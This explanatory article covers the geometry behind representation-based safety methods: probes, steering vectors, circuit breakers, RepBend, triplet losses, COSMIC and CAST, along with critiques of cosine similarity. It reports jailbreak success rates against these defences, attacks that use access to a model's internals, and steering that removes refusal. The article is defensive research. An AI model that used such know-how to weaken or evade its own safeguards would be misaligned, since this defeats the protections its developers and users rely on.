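# Cosine similarity and norm balls in representation-based AI safety methods: the geometric assumptions and their critics

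## Vectors, angles and distances inside a neural network

Representation-based safety methods monitor or change an AI system through the numbers its neural network computes internally, not only through its input and output text. Researchers use them to detect that a model is processing a harmful request, to make it refuse more or less often, and to train it to resist attacks. These numbers form long lists, or vectors, so the methods use tools from geometry, commonly cosine similarity and norm balls. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors, and researchers usually take a small angle as a sign that the vectors represent related content. A norm ball is the set of all points within a fixed distance of some vector, and researchers use it to define the small changes a model should withstand. Both uses depend on assumptions about what angles and distances mean inside a network,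 and critics dispute those assumptions.

### From text to activations to probabilities

A neural network turns an input into an output in a series of steps called layers. The vector it computes at a given layer for a given input is called an activation or a representation. Most people in the field use the two words interchangeably, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) do in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

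Most language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens next in terms of the residual stream, a running vector for each token that passes through the whole network. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token's vector at a time. Each part computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far.

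The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. A prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations, counting one per token after each layer, and each is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

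The model rescales the residual stream vector to a standard length before each part of a layer processes it. Ferrando and colleagues explain that the common procedure subtracts the average of the coordinates and then places the vector on a sphere whose radius is the square root of the dimension, which is 64 for 4,096 dimensions. Llama 2 and similar models skip the subtraction. Both versions then multiply each coordinate by a learned factor. This rescaling largely removes the vector's overall length from what a layer receives but keeps its direction. Length still matters when another vector is added to the residual stream, because the same addition changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one.

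After the last layer the model has to choose a next token. For every token in its vocabulary it holds one more vector, the unembedding. The inner product of that vector with the last activation (multiply matching coordinates, then add up) gives the token's score, and a function with the name softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write λ(x) for the last activation after the text x and γ(y) for the unembedding of token y. The probability of y is then

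P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)),

where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. Take a toy model with two dimensions and two tokens, "yes" with unembedding (1, 0) and "no" with unembedding (0, 1). If the last activation is (3, 4), the scores are 3 and 4, and the softmax gives "yes" 27% and "no" 73%. Only the gap between the scores matters. Adding 100 to both would change nothing, and each extra point of gap multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

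### Lengths, balls and angles

The ordinary length of a vector u is its L2 norm, the square root of the inner product of u with itself. It is the p = 2 case of the Lp norm, which raises the absolute value of each coordinate to the power p, adds the results, and takes the p-th root. As p grows, the norm approaches the largest absolute value among the coordinates, which is called the L-infinity norm. The vector (3, 4) has L2 norm 5 and L-infinity norm 4.

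The distance between two vectors is the norm of their difference. A norm ball with centre c and radius ε (epsilon) contains every point v with ‖v − c‖ ≤ ε. Under the L2 norm it is a round ball. Under the L-infinity norm it is a cube, because each coordinate can move by up to ε independently. The two shapes are fairly similar in two or three dimensions, but in 4,096 dimensions the cube's corners lie at an L2 distance of 64ε from the centre, so a change that is small under the L-infinity norm can be large under the L2 norm.

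Cosine similarity divides the length out:

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), with L2 norms in the denominator.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so it ranges from 0 to 2. It is not a distance in the strict mathematical sense, because the distances from one vector to another through a third can add up to less than the direct distance. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, each 45-degree step has a cosine distance of about 0.29, but the cosine distance from the first vector to the last is 1.

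Cosine similarity and L2 distance can differ on how close two vectors are, because cosine similarity ignores length. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, and their inner product is 12 + 12 = 24, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Their difference is (−1, 1), so the L2 distance is about 1.41. If we multiply the second vector by ten, the inner product becomes 240 and the lengths are 5 and 50, so the cosine is still 0.96. But the difference is now (−37, −26), and the L2 distance is about 45.2, roughly 32 times larger than before. For vectors of length 1, the squared L2 distance equals 2 − 2cos(u, v), so each measure determines the other.

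### Concepts as directions

Geometry alone does not connect any of this to meaning. The link is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the version that made the term popular. Each concept i (they call it a feature) has a direction Wᵢ, and an activation is a weighted sum of such directions,

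h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …,

where xᵢ is how strongly concept i is present. A French sentence about a queen would, on this picture, have an activation with a fair amount of a "French" direction and a fair amount of a "female" direction in it. The computation that works out the weights from the text can be as complicated as one likes. Only the step from weights to activation is linear.

The idea is older than the term. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that language models' word vectors obeyed a kind of arithmetic, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Tests of such analogies have used cosine similarity from early on, usually by picking the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. Accuracy depends on which analogies are tested. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe word vectors reached 75%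 accuracy on one set of analogies but stayed below 30% on a larger one.

A space of 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Two directions picked at random in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.016 in absolute value. A language model presumably deals with far more than 4,096 concepts, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues proposed that networks use almost perpendicular directions to store more concepts than they have dimensions, which they call superposition. This causes some interference, because one active concept looks like a faint trace of many others. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes storing a concept linearly from being able to read it off linearly, and shows that even when both conditions hold, the number of storable concepts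 can be exponential in the number of neurons.

In its strong form, the hypothesis is that every concept a network uses is a direction. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. Plenty of evidence supports the weak form, that some concepts are directions. But as they point out, the weak form is very hard to refute, and a success with one concept in one model does not carry over to other concepts or models. Despite these problems, the number of new papers with the term rose from 2 in 2022 to 447 in 2025 by their count, and a substantial share of the literature takes the hypothesis as a working assumption that justifies linear tools.

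"Linear" also has more than one meaning here. Park and colleagues separate three. A concept can be a direction along which matched pairs differ ("king" and "queen", "man" and "woman"), something a linear formula can measure, or something one can change by adding a vector. At the very end of the network the softmax ties the first two together. Divide the formula for "queen" by the formula for "king" and take the logarithm, and what remains is

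log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

The difference between two words' unembeddings linearly measures the choice between those words. If all male–female word pairs differ along one shared direction, that direction measures gender for all of them. Lee and colleagues caution that such proofs cover only the last layer. In the studies they review, probing and steering for sentiment and toxicity worked best in the middle layers, where no such proof applies.

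### Reading, steering and training

Safety researchers use the linear representation hypothesis in three ways, often under the name representation engineering. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the whole approach as built on this hypothesis.

One use of vectors is to detect concepts in a network's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on those activations without changing the network. For a yes-or-no concept, it has a vector w and a number b, fitted on labelled examples so that w·h + b is positive when the concept is present in the activation h and negative when it is absent. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method and compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a model. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the paper's probes misclassified 99%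 of images when they used the raw pixels and 31% when they used the last block of layers. The later layers contain no new information about the image, but they represent it in a form that a linear classifier can use.

Probe results depend heavily on how researchers define the concept. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues fitted probes to a small GPT model trained on records of Othello games. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for whether it held "my stone" or "your stone" reached 99%. Ferrando and colleagues stress that even an accurate probe shows only that activations correlate with a concept, not that the model uses that information for its output.

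Steering changes a model's activations as it runs by adding a steering vector v, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common way to compute v is to average the activations over texts that have some property and subtract the average over texts that lack it. Ferrando and colleagues describe an experiment in which subtracting multiples of a sentiment direction from the residual stream was enough to make a model write text of the opposite sentiment. Lee and colleagues recount a well-known case in which researchers at Anthropic amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers drifted towards the bridge. However, Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls steering "often brittle and unreliable".

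The remaining use of angles and distances is in training, which adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. For an ordinary language model, the loss is computed from the output probabilities, and it is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that actually followed. Engineers can also compute a loss from hidden activations. Representation rerouting uses a loss based on an angle, which pushes activations on harmful text towards zero cosine similarity with their original values. Latent adversarial training trains a model under the worst perturbation of its hidden activations within an allowed set, commonly a norm ball.

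### Four assumptions

A direction does not by itself bring angles or distances with it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go through the common formulations of the hypothesis and find that none of them strictly requires an inner product; cosines and norms come in with the evidence people offer for it. A probe and a steering vector may both be lists of 4,096 numbers, but one is a recipe for getting a number out of an activation and the other is a shift of the activation, and comparing them takes some further geometry. Even perpendicular directions are an extra. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists them as one of several stronger properties that a linear representation might or might not have. Someone can therefore accept that concepts are directions and still doubt any of the following, on which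 safety methods rely in varying combinations:

1. The angle between two vectors in activation space measures how related their contents are.
2. A cosine of zero between two directions means that the two concepts are independent, so that changing one leaves the other as it was.
3. Two changes that cover an equal distance are equally large changes for the model or for the people who use it.
4. Every point in a norm ball is a state worth defending against.

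## Safety methods built on angles and distances between activations

Representation rerouting uses both an angle and a distance, so it depends on several of these assumptions at once. Zou, Phan and colleagues proposed it in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) as a defence against jailbreaks, which are manipulations that get a model to write what its developers trained it to refuse. Refusal training mostly affects how a model begins its answer, so an attacker who gets past the beginning can often get the harmful text. Zou and colleagues wanted to disrupt the activations a model computes while it writes harmful text, whichever jailbreak was used.

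### How representation rerouting works

The method uses two datasets. The circuit breaker set holds harmful requests and answers written by an uncensored language model. The retain set holds text on which the model should not change, including ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, already refused most harmful requests, so Zou and colleagues made two adjustments. They added proper refusals to the retain set so that training would not weaken the model's refusals. They also removed the requests from the circuit breaker set, leaving only the answers, because a request could have triggered a refusal and produced the activations of a refusing model.

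Training compares two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and the other receives LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. Both copies process the same text, and the loss compares their activations at layers 10 and 20. Write h for the activation in the frozen copy and h′ for the activation in the adapted copy. On harmful text the loss is

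L_harm = ReLU(cos(h, h′)),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others alone. On text from the retain set it is the L2 distance,

L_retain = ‖h − h′‖.

At step t of T, the total is

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_harm + α(t/2T) · L_retain.

For Llama-3, α was 10 and T was 150. The weight on harmful text therefore fell from 10 to 5 over the run, while the weight on retained text rose from 0 to 5. Training took 20 minutes on a single GPU.

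Only the loss on retained text depends on the length of h′. Suppose h is (3, 4). On harmful text, an h′ of (−4, 3) has a cosine of zero with h, so the loss is zero. The loss is also zero for (−400, 300) and for (−3, −4), the exact opposite of h, because the ReLU makes it zero at all angles of 90 degrees or more. On retained text, the loss would be about 7 for (−4, 3) and about 500 for (−400, 300).

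On harmful text, the method relies on the assumption that angles measure how related two contents are. It also relies on a version of the independence assumption, that an activation perpendicular to the original should be useless to the process that was producing the harmful answer. Whether a zero cosine also removes the information is a separate question. On retained text, the method penalises a step of length 1 by the same amount in every direction, so it assumes that equal distances are equally large changes for the model.

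### The choice of a cosine and the results

An earlier method, RMU, makes a model unlearn hazardous knowledge by moving activations to a chosen point. As Zou and colleagues describe it, its loss on hazardous text is ‖h′ − αr‖, where r is a fixed random direction and α is a large constant (unrelated to the α above). RMU relies on the assumption about equal distances and does not use angles directly. But a random direction is almost perpendicular to most others, so an activation that reached RMU's target would usually come close to satisfying the rerouting loss too.

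Zou and colleagues objected that RMU's constant takes a lot of tuning. They considered removing it by rescaling both vectors to length 1, but argued that the random target was unnecessary. To make an activation as unhelpful as possible to the harmful process, one can push it away from its original direction without specifying a new direction.

The experiments only partly support choosing the cosine loss. On Llama-3, the RMU loss failed to converge. A variant that used a new random target with all-positive coordinates at each step did converge, but attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, random targets gave lower attack success than the cosine loss (6.1% with positive coordinates, compared with 7.0% for the cosine loss) but somewhat reduced general ability. The cosine loss was more stable and better balanced robustness with general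 ability, but two models are limited evidence, and RMU's failure to converge could be partly due to the tuning it requires.

The main results are averages of attack success over ten conditions, one with plain harmful requests and nine with attacks that did not appear in training. MT-Bench tests conversational ability, with scores up to 10. The last row gives refusals on 500 ordinary requests from real users.

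| | Llama-3, original | Llama-3, rerouted | Mistral, original | Mistral, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |
| MT-Bench | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |
| Refusals of ordinary requests | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 3.4% |

These reductions are large, and the main visible drawback is the extra refusals, but it is less clear how much the angle contributes. Zou and colleagues also trained probes on the same two datasets and stopped the model whenever a probe flagged a token as harmful. They set the probes to cause about as many false refusals as rerouting did. Over five conditions on Llama-3, attack success fell from 32.6% to 9.0% with a linear probe, to 6.8% with a small neural network as the probe, and to 3.1% with rerouting. The linear probe, which needs neither cosines nor norms, achieved about four fifths of the reduction that rerouting did. The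 comparison somewhat favors the probes, because the attackers did not know about them and did not try to evade them.

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* that, in later evaluations, circuit breakers were less effective against some attackers with access to a model's internals.

### The gradient of a cosine, and why activations might grow

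Zou and colleagues found that the norms of the rerouted model's activations often increased dramatically on harmful text, although nothing in training controlled them. In one example on Mistral, the cosines fell only slightly while the norms in later layers rose sharply.

The gradient of the cosine suggests one explanation. The gradient is the direction of steepest increase, and training moves against it to lower a loss. Let u be the vector that can move and v the one that stays fixed. The cosine is u·v divided by ‖u‖‖v‖. The derivative of u·v with respect to u is v, and the derivative of ‖u‖ is u/‖u‖, so the quotient rule gives

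∇cos = v / (‖u‖‖v‖) − (u·v) u / (‖u‖³‖v‖) = (1/‖u‖) · ( v/‖v‖ − cos(u, v) · u/‖u‖ ).

The bracket is the direction of v minus its component along u. The remainder is perpendicular to u because its inner product with u is cos(u, v) − cos(u, v) = 0. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) states the same result as a projection, and *Right Makes Might* (2026) derives it for the hidden states of a language model.

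The gradient of cosine similarity with respect to u has length equal to the sine of the angle between u and v, divided by ‖u‖. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the sine is 0.28. The gradient is (0.0448, −0.0336), which has length 0.28/5 = 0.056. Making u ten times longer would divide that length by ten. If u and v point the same way, the sine is zero, so the gradient is zero too.

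A step perpendicular to a vector always makes the vector longer, by Pythagoras. A vector of length 5 that takes a perpendicular step of length 1 ends up with length √26, or about 5.1. Gradient steps on the cosine are perpendicular to the vector, so they lengthen it whether they raise or lower the cosine. *The Hidden Pitfalls of the Cosine Similarity Loss* (2024) examines the consequences for self-supervised learning, where training pulls the vectors of related inputs together. Long vectors turn more slowly, because the gradient is inversely proportional to the vector's length and a step of a given size turns a long vector through a smaller angle. A vector ten times as long therefore needs roughly a hundred times as many steps. In the paper's simulation, which moved random points in 20 dimensions until their average cosine exceeded 0.999, large norms slowed progress about a hundredfold, while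 large starting angles slowed it only about twofold.

Representation rerouting starts at a cosine of 1, the target value in self-supervised learning, because LoRA adapters normally have no effect at first and the two copies of the model are therefore identical. In exact arithmetic, the rerouting loss has a gradient of zero at this point, so it could not change the model. Rounding errors presumably get training started, helped by common optimisers such as Adam, which scale up small gradients.

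The argument that perpendicular steps make norms grow applies only indirectly to language models. The points in the simulation moved freely, whereas training a language model changes its weights, and the activations move as a result. Let g be the gradient with respect to an activation u, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of u's coordinates with respect to the weights. A small gradient step on the weights, of size η, changes the activation by about −η J Jᵀ g. The matrix J Jᵀ can stretch and turn g, so the change in u is generally not perpendicular to u, even when g is.

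For the same u and v, if J Jᵀ multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and leaves the second unchanged, a small step to lower the cosine moves u in the direction (−0.1792, 0.0336), which makes it shorter. If J Jᵀ multiplies the second coordinate by 4 instead, the step makes u longer. The same weights are also used for every other token and text in the batch, including the text in the retain set. Growth is therefore not guaranteed, and the safer conclusion is that the rerouting loss does nothing to prevent it.

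Another, simpler possible reason is that a layer can easily turn an activation by adding a large vector to it. If h′ is h plus a perpendicular vector, then cos(h, h′) equals ‖h‖/‖h′‖. To bring the cosine down to 0.1, h′ has to be ten times as long as h, and it still contains all of h. This cannot be the full explanation either, because in the Mistral example the norms rose sharply but the cosines barely moved.

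Whatever its cause, the growth probably affects the model, because what later layers add barely changes the direction of a vector that has become ten times longer. Some of the method's effect could therefore come from the vector's length, which the method's loss on harmful text does not measure.

### Distances, clusters and triplets

RepBend, which Yousefpour and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the angle on harmful text with a distance. Simko and colleagues give its loss, apart from a term that keeps the output probabilities stable, as

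L = ½‖h′_b − h_b‖ − α‖h′_h − h_h‖ − β · (average cosine among the new harmful activations),

where b marks benign text and h harmful text. The first term keeps benign activations in place, the second pushes harmful ones away from where they were, and the third gathers the harmful ones into a narrow cone. RepBend needs equal distances to be equally large changes, and for the third term it needs angles to measure relatedness.

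The second term has no lower limit. The loss keeps falling as the harmful activations move farther away, so someone has to decide when to stop. A cosine is bounded, and the ReLU in representation rerouting stops the push at 90 degrees. Simko and colleagues tested the public RepBend version of Llama 3 8B and found serious damage. It scored 49% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 75% for the original model, and some of its answers trailed off into gibberish. The Mistral version showed no such drop on GSM8K, so the damage may come from the Llama training run rather than from the method.

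Simko and colleagues propose a loss that covers both methods. A triplet loss, familiar from face recognition, takes an anchor a, a positive example p that should be close to it and a negative example n that should be far away:

L = ReLU(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m).

The loss is zero when the negative is at least the margin m farther from the anchor than the positive is. Simko and colleagues use two such losses. For harmful text, the anchor is a new harmful activation, the positive is the average of the new harmful activations in the batch, and the negative is the old activation on the same text. For benign text, the anchor is a new benign activation, the positive is its old value, and the negative is that same harmful average. Another term keeps the output probabilities on benign text close to the original model's.

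Their proof that representation rerouting is a special case takes two steps. The distance on benign text is never negative, so putting it inside a ReLU changes nothing, and it becomes a triplet loss with the distance to the negative set to zero. (The proof puts the benign margin at 1 and a table in the same paper puts it at 0. Zero is right, but a constant would not affect training.) On harmful text, the cosine is 1 minus the cosine distance, so

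ReLU(cos(h, h′)) = ReLU(0 − d_cos(h, h′) + 1),

which is a triplet loss with the distance to the positive set to zero and a margin of 1.

The proof for RepBend is looser. It leaves out the term on output probabilities and assumes a margin so large that the ReLU never takes effect. It also has to convert the average cosine among the harmful activations into a distance from their mean, and to do this it treats the mean of the rescaled vectors as having length 1, which is true only if they all point the same way. The conclusion mostly holds, because the average cosine among the vectors and their average cosine with the mean both rise with the length of the mean. The same arrangements are therefore best for both, although the two losses are not equal.

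A triplet with one distance set to zero is only a pair, so the triplet description is partly a relabeling. But it shows which relations each method does not constrain. Representation rerouting does not pull the new harmful activations together, and neither it nor RepBend pushes new benign and new harmful activations apart.

The distance d in the new method is a balanced mix of L2 and cosine distance. Simko and colleagues explain that cosine similarity captures meaning but ignores scale, which also matters. However, their margins of 500 for benign text and 1,500 for harmful text give scale far more weight. Cosine distance can never exceed 2, so only the L2 part can satisfy margins that large. The method therefore relies mostly on the assumption about equal distances, although it formally needs the assumption about angles too.

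In the hardest test, the attacker had access to the model's internals and six attempts at each of 41 harmful requests. The numbers below are how many requests succeeded at least once on Llama 3 8B, according to two automatic judges.

| | StrongREJECT judge | HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37 | 41 |
| Circuit breakers | 12 | 37 |
| RepBend | 16 | 30 |
| Triplet | 5 | 27 |
| Triplet with adversarial examples | 2 | 31 |

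The judges' scores differ so widely because the HarmBench judge often classifies an answer as harmful based on its opening words, even if nonsense follows. The triplet models did better than circuit breakers under either judge, but the results on Mistral were less clear. StrongREJECT counted 14 successful attacks against the triplet model and 17 against circuit breakers, while HarmBench counted 40 and 35.

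The method in the last row of the table adds a small module trained to alter hidden activations to produce harmful answers, then trains the model on the results. This resembles latent adversarial training, but a learned linear map generates the perturbations, so the method does not rely on the assumption that every point in a norm ball is worth defending against.

When Simko and colleagues removed the term that separates benign from harmful activations, the number of successful attacks, as judged by StrongREJECT, fell from 5 to 3. The difference is too small to show that the term does harm, but there is no sign that it helps in this test. The best support for the term comes from a different measurement. For each harmful request, Simko and colleagues compared how far a defence moved the activations on translated or reformatted versions with how far it moved them on the original, and took the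 worst ratio. For L2 distance, this ratio averaged 0.63 for circuit breakers, 0.78 for the defence without the separating term and 0.80 with it. The shift in activations therefore carried over to other formats, but treating the ratio as a measure of safety again assumes that equal distances are equally large changes.

### Cosines that select a direction or trigger a refusal

Cosine similarity is also used in methods that don't retrain the model. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) uses it to choose a steering vector for refusal. Earlier methods tested many candidate vectors and searched the model's answers for typical refusal phrases, which misses refusals in unusual words.

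COSMIC computes the average activation on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts, at every layer and at the last five token positions before the answer. Each difference between the two averages is a candidate vector, so a model with 32 layers has 160 candidates. The method then picks the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless activations have the lowest cosine similarity, on the reasoning that refusal shows most clearly there. At those layers, it computes two cosine similarities for each candidate. The first compares the average activation on harmless prompts after adding the vector with the normal average on harmful prompts. The second compares the average activation on harmful prompts after removing the vector's direction with the normal average on harmless prompts. COSMIC selects the candidate with the highest sum of the two.

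Some of that similarity is automatic, because adding the difference between two averages to the one subtracted gives exactly the other, with a cosine of 1. The score is still informative because COSMIC computes it on new prompts and after other layers have processed the change.

Of these methods, COSMIC depends most on the assumption that angles measure relatedness, since it uses angles to choose both the layers and the vector. Siu and colleagues reasonably argue that distances would penalise differences in how strongly a behaviour shows, while a cosine measures only its direction. They also claim, incorrectly, that cosine similarity does not depend on where the origin lies. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96, but moving the origin to (3, 3) turns them into (0, 1) and (1, 0), which have a cosine of 0.

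COSMIC nevertheless works about as well as the search for phrases on most of the eight models compared. When Siu and colleagues instructed six models to refuse every prompt during the selection stage, the search for phrases could not work because the answers carried no information, but COSMIC still found vectors that were mostly about as effective as before. It does depend partly on outputs, because it discards candidates that change the output probabilities on harmless prompts too much. Cosine similarity seems able to identify a useful direction but not how far to move along it. In models with weak safety training, adding the chosen vector once reduced compliance with harmful requests by 10 to 20%. Adding it at two or three times the strength gave erratic results, and Gemma-2-9B-IT, from which Siu and colleagues had first removed refusal, then complied more often than with no steering at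 all.

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use a cosine as a switch. Adding a refusal vector to every activation makes a model refuse harmless requests too, so their method, CAST, adds it only when the activation passes a test:

h′ = h + f(cos(h, proj_c h)) · αv.

Here v is the refusal vector and c is a condition vector extracted from harmful and harmless prompts. The projection proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c. The function f is 1 if the cosine is on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 otherwise.

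CAST's formula scores an activation h by the cosine between h and its projection onto the condition vector c. The projection points along c when h leans towards c and along −c when h leans away from it, so the score equals the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. An activation that leans towards the condition therefore gets the same score as one that leans equally against it. With c = (1, 0), for example, (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both score 0.6. In practice, CAST first applies the squashing function tanh to the coordinates of the projection, but h and −h still get the same score.

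The switch still works well. On 450 harmful prompts, CAST raised the refusal rate of Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model with little safety training, from 19.3% to 83.3%. On 500 harmless prompts, refusals rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. An automatic search chose the layer, the threshold and the side of the threshold that best separated the training prompts. For this model, that meant refusing when the score at layer 7 was *below* 0.048, so harmful prompts tended to be closer to perpendicular to the "harmful" vector than harmless prompts were.

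This is the opposite of what we would expect if a small angle simply meant related content, but CAST only needs a number that differs between harmful and harmless prompts. Users can determine from labelled examples which side of the threshold indicates harmful prompts, but they must search again for both the threshold and the side when they change the layer or model.

Later methods for selective steering also use other signals. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), SafeSwitch uses a trained probe to decide when to intervene, and AdaSteer adjusts steering strength using one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. AlphaSteer learns how to steer each input under a mathematical constraint that should leave benign activations almost unchanged.

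## The same model can have different cosines

The most serious argument against cosine similarity is mathematical. It targets the assumption that the angle between two activations measures how related their contents are, and it has three premises:

1. Some changes to a network's internal coordinates leave every output exactly as it was.
2. Those changes alter the cosines between the network's activations.
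3. A quantity that can vary while the network's function stays fixed carries no information about that function.

If all three hold, a cosine of 0.8 between two activations reflects only the choice of coordinates. Another network with the same behaviour could have a cosine of 0 between the corresponding activations.

A two-dimensional example illustrates the first two premises. Suppose a network computes the activations (1, 1) and (1, −1) for two inputs, and the next layer takes their inner product with the weights (2, 5). The results are 7 and −3. If we multiply the first coordinate of each activation by three, giving (3, 1) and (3, −1), and divide the first weight by three, the results are still 7 and −3. But the cosine between the activations rises from 0 to 0.8, because their inner product is now 9 − 1 = 8 and both have length √10. This kind of change is a function-preserving transformation.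 Some papers call the freedom to make it a gauge freedom, a term from physics.

### A recommender system with free axes

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked out the argument for matrix factorisation, a standard method for recommending films or products. The data form a matrix X with a row for each user and a column for each item. The model learns two matrices, A and B, such that XABᵀ approximates X. Each row of B is an item's vector, each row of XA is a user's vector, and the inner product of the two predicts the user's interest in the item. Practitioners often measure the similarity of two items by the cosine between their vectors, although training used only inner products.

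Training also needs a regulariser, a penalty that keeps the model from fitting noise. Steck and colleagues compared two versions of the loss:

product penalty: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

separate penalties: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The product penalty is equivalent to randomly dropping parts of the input during training. The separate penalties resemble weight decay, which keeps individual weights small.

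With the product penalty, A and B affect the loss only through ABᵀ. If D is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ gives the product ADD⁻¹Bᵀ, which equals ABᵀ. The predictions and the loss are therefore the same for every such D, but the replacement rescales each axis of the item vectors by its own factor.

The most extreme case is when the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items. One solution is then A = B = VS^½, where V is a square matrix whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1, and S is a diagonal matrix whose entries depend on the data and on λ. Choosing D = S^½ gives A = VS and B = V. The item vectors are then the rows of V, so any two different items have a cosine of zero. Steck and colleagues call this "quite a bizarre result", since each item is similar only to itself. Choosing D = S^−½ gives B = VS, and the item cosines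 are generally no longer zero.

An example with two equally popular items shows how much the cosines can change. The rows of V are then (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Suppose the entries of S are 0.9 and 0.3.

| Item vectors | Cosine between the items | Predicted scores for a user who chose only item 1 |
|---|---|---|
| V | 0 | 0.6 and 0.3 |
| VS^½ | 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.3 |
| VS | 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.3 |

Steck and colleagues also ran a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items. They sorted the items into five clusters and generated each user's choices from that user's preferences among the clusters, so they knew which items were truly similar. They fitted 50-dimensional vectors to these choices. Under the product penalty, three reasonable choices of D gave very different patterns of item cosines, and the separate penalties gave another. They compared the patterns visually and did not score how well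 each one recovered the clusters, so the simulation shows that the cosines vary but not how often they mislead.

The separate penalties remove the freedom to choose D. Suppose that an axis has length a in the user matrix and b in the item matrix. Stretching it by d in the first and shrinking it by d in the second makes its penalty a²d² + b²/d², which is smallest when the two resulting lengths are equal. Training therefore fixes d and leaves only rotations, which do not affect cosines. The cosines are now unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, where different layers can have different penalties, but they did not test any.

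### Shifting every unembedding

A language model's unembeddings, the vectors that turn the last activation into a score for each token, can also change without changing the model's probabilities. Nielsen and Grivas (2026), in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, prove that for any two unembeddings, one can build a model that gives the same probabilities for all inputs but has a cosine of exactly 1 or −1 between those two. Adding one vector c to every unembedding changes every score by the same amount, λ(x)·c, where λ(x) is the last activation, so the gaps between the scores, and therefore the probabilities, stay the same.

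In the toy model from the first section, "yes" had the unembedding (1, 0) and "no" had (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. Adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), with a cosine of 220/221, or about 0.995. For the last activation (3, 4), the scores rise from 3 and 4 to 73 and 74, and the probabilities stay at 27% and 73%. Subtracting (0.5, 0.5) from the original vectors gives (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), with a cosine of −1. Adding (1, −2) gives (2, −2) and (1, −1), with a cosine of exactly 1. (Some models reuse their unembeddings as the starting vectors of input tokens. In those models the shift is harmless only if the input keeps its own unshifted copy.)

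Subtracting the average unembedding before computing cosines gives all shifted versions of the model the same cosines. But *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026) shows that even then, tokens whose unembeddings have a low cosine can both be likely after the same text. For example, three tokens could have unembeddings (0.1, 1), (0.1, −1) and (−0.2, 0), which average to zero. The first two point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.98. Yet if the last activation is (100, 0), the three scores are 10, 10 and −20, so the first two tokens each get a probability of about 50%.

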